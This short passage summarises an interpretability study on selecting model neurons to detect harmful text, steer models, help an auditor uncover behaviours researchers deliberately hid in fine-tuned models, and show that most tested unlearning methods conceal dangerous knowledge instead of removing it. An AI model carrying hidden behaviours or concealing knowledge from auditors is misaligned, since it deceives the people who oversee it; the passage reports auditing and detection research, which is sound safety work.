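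There is some evidence that neurons are useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activated each one and what it output, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also beaten SAEs. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.
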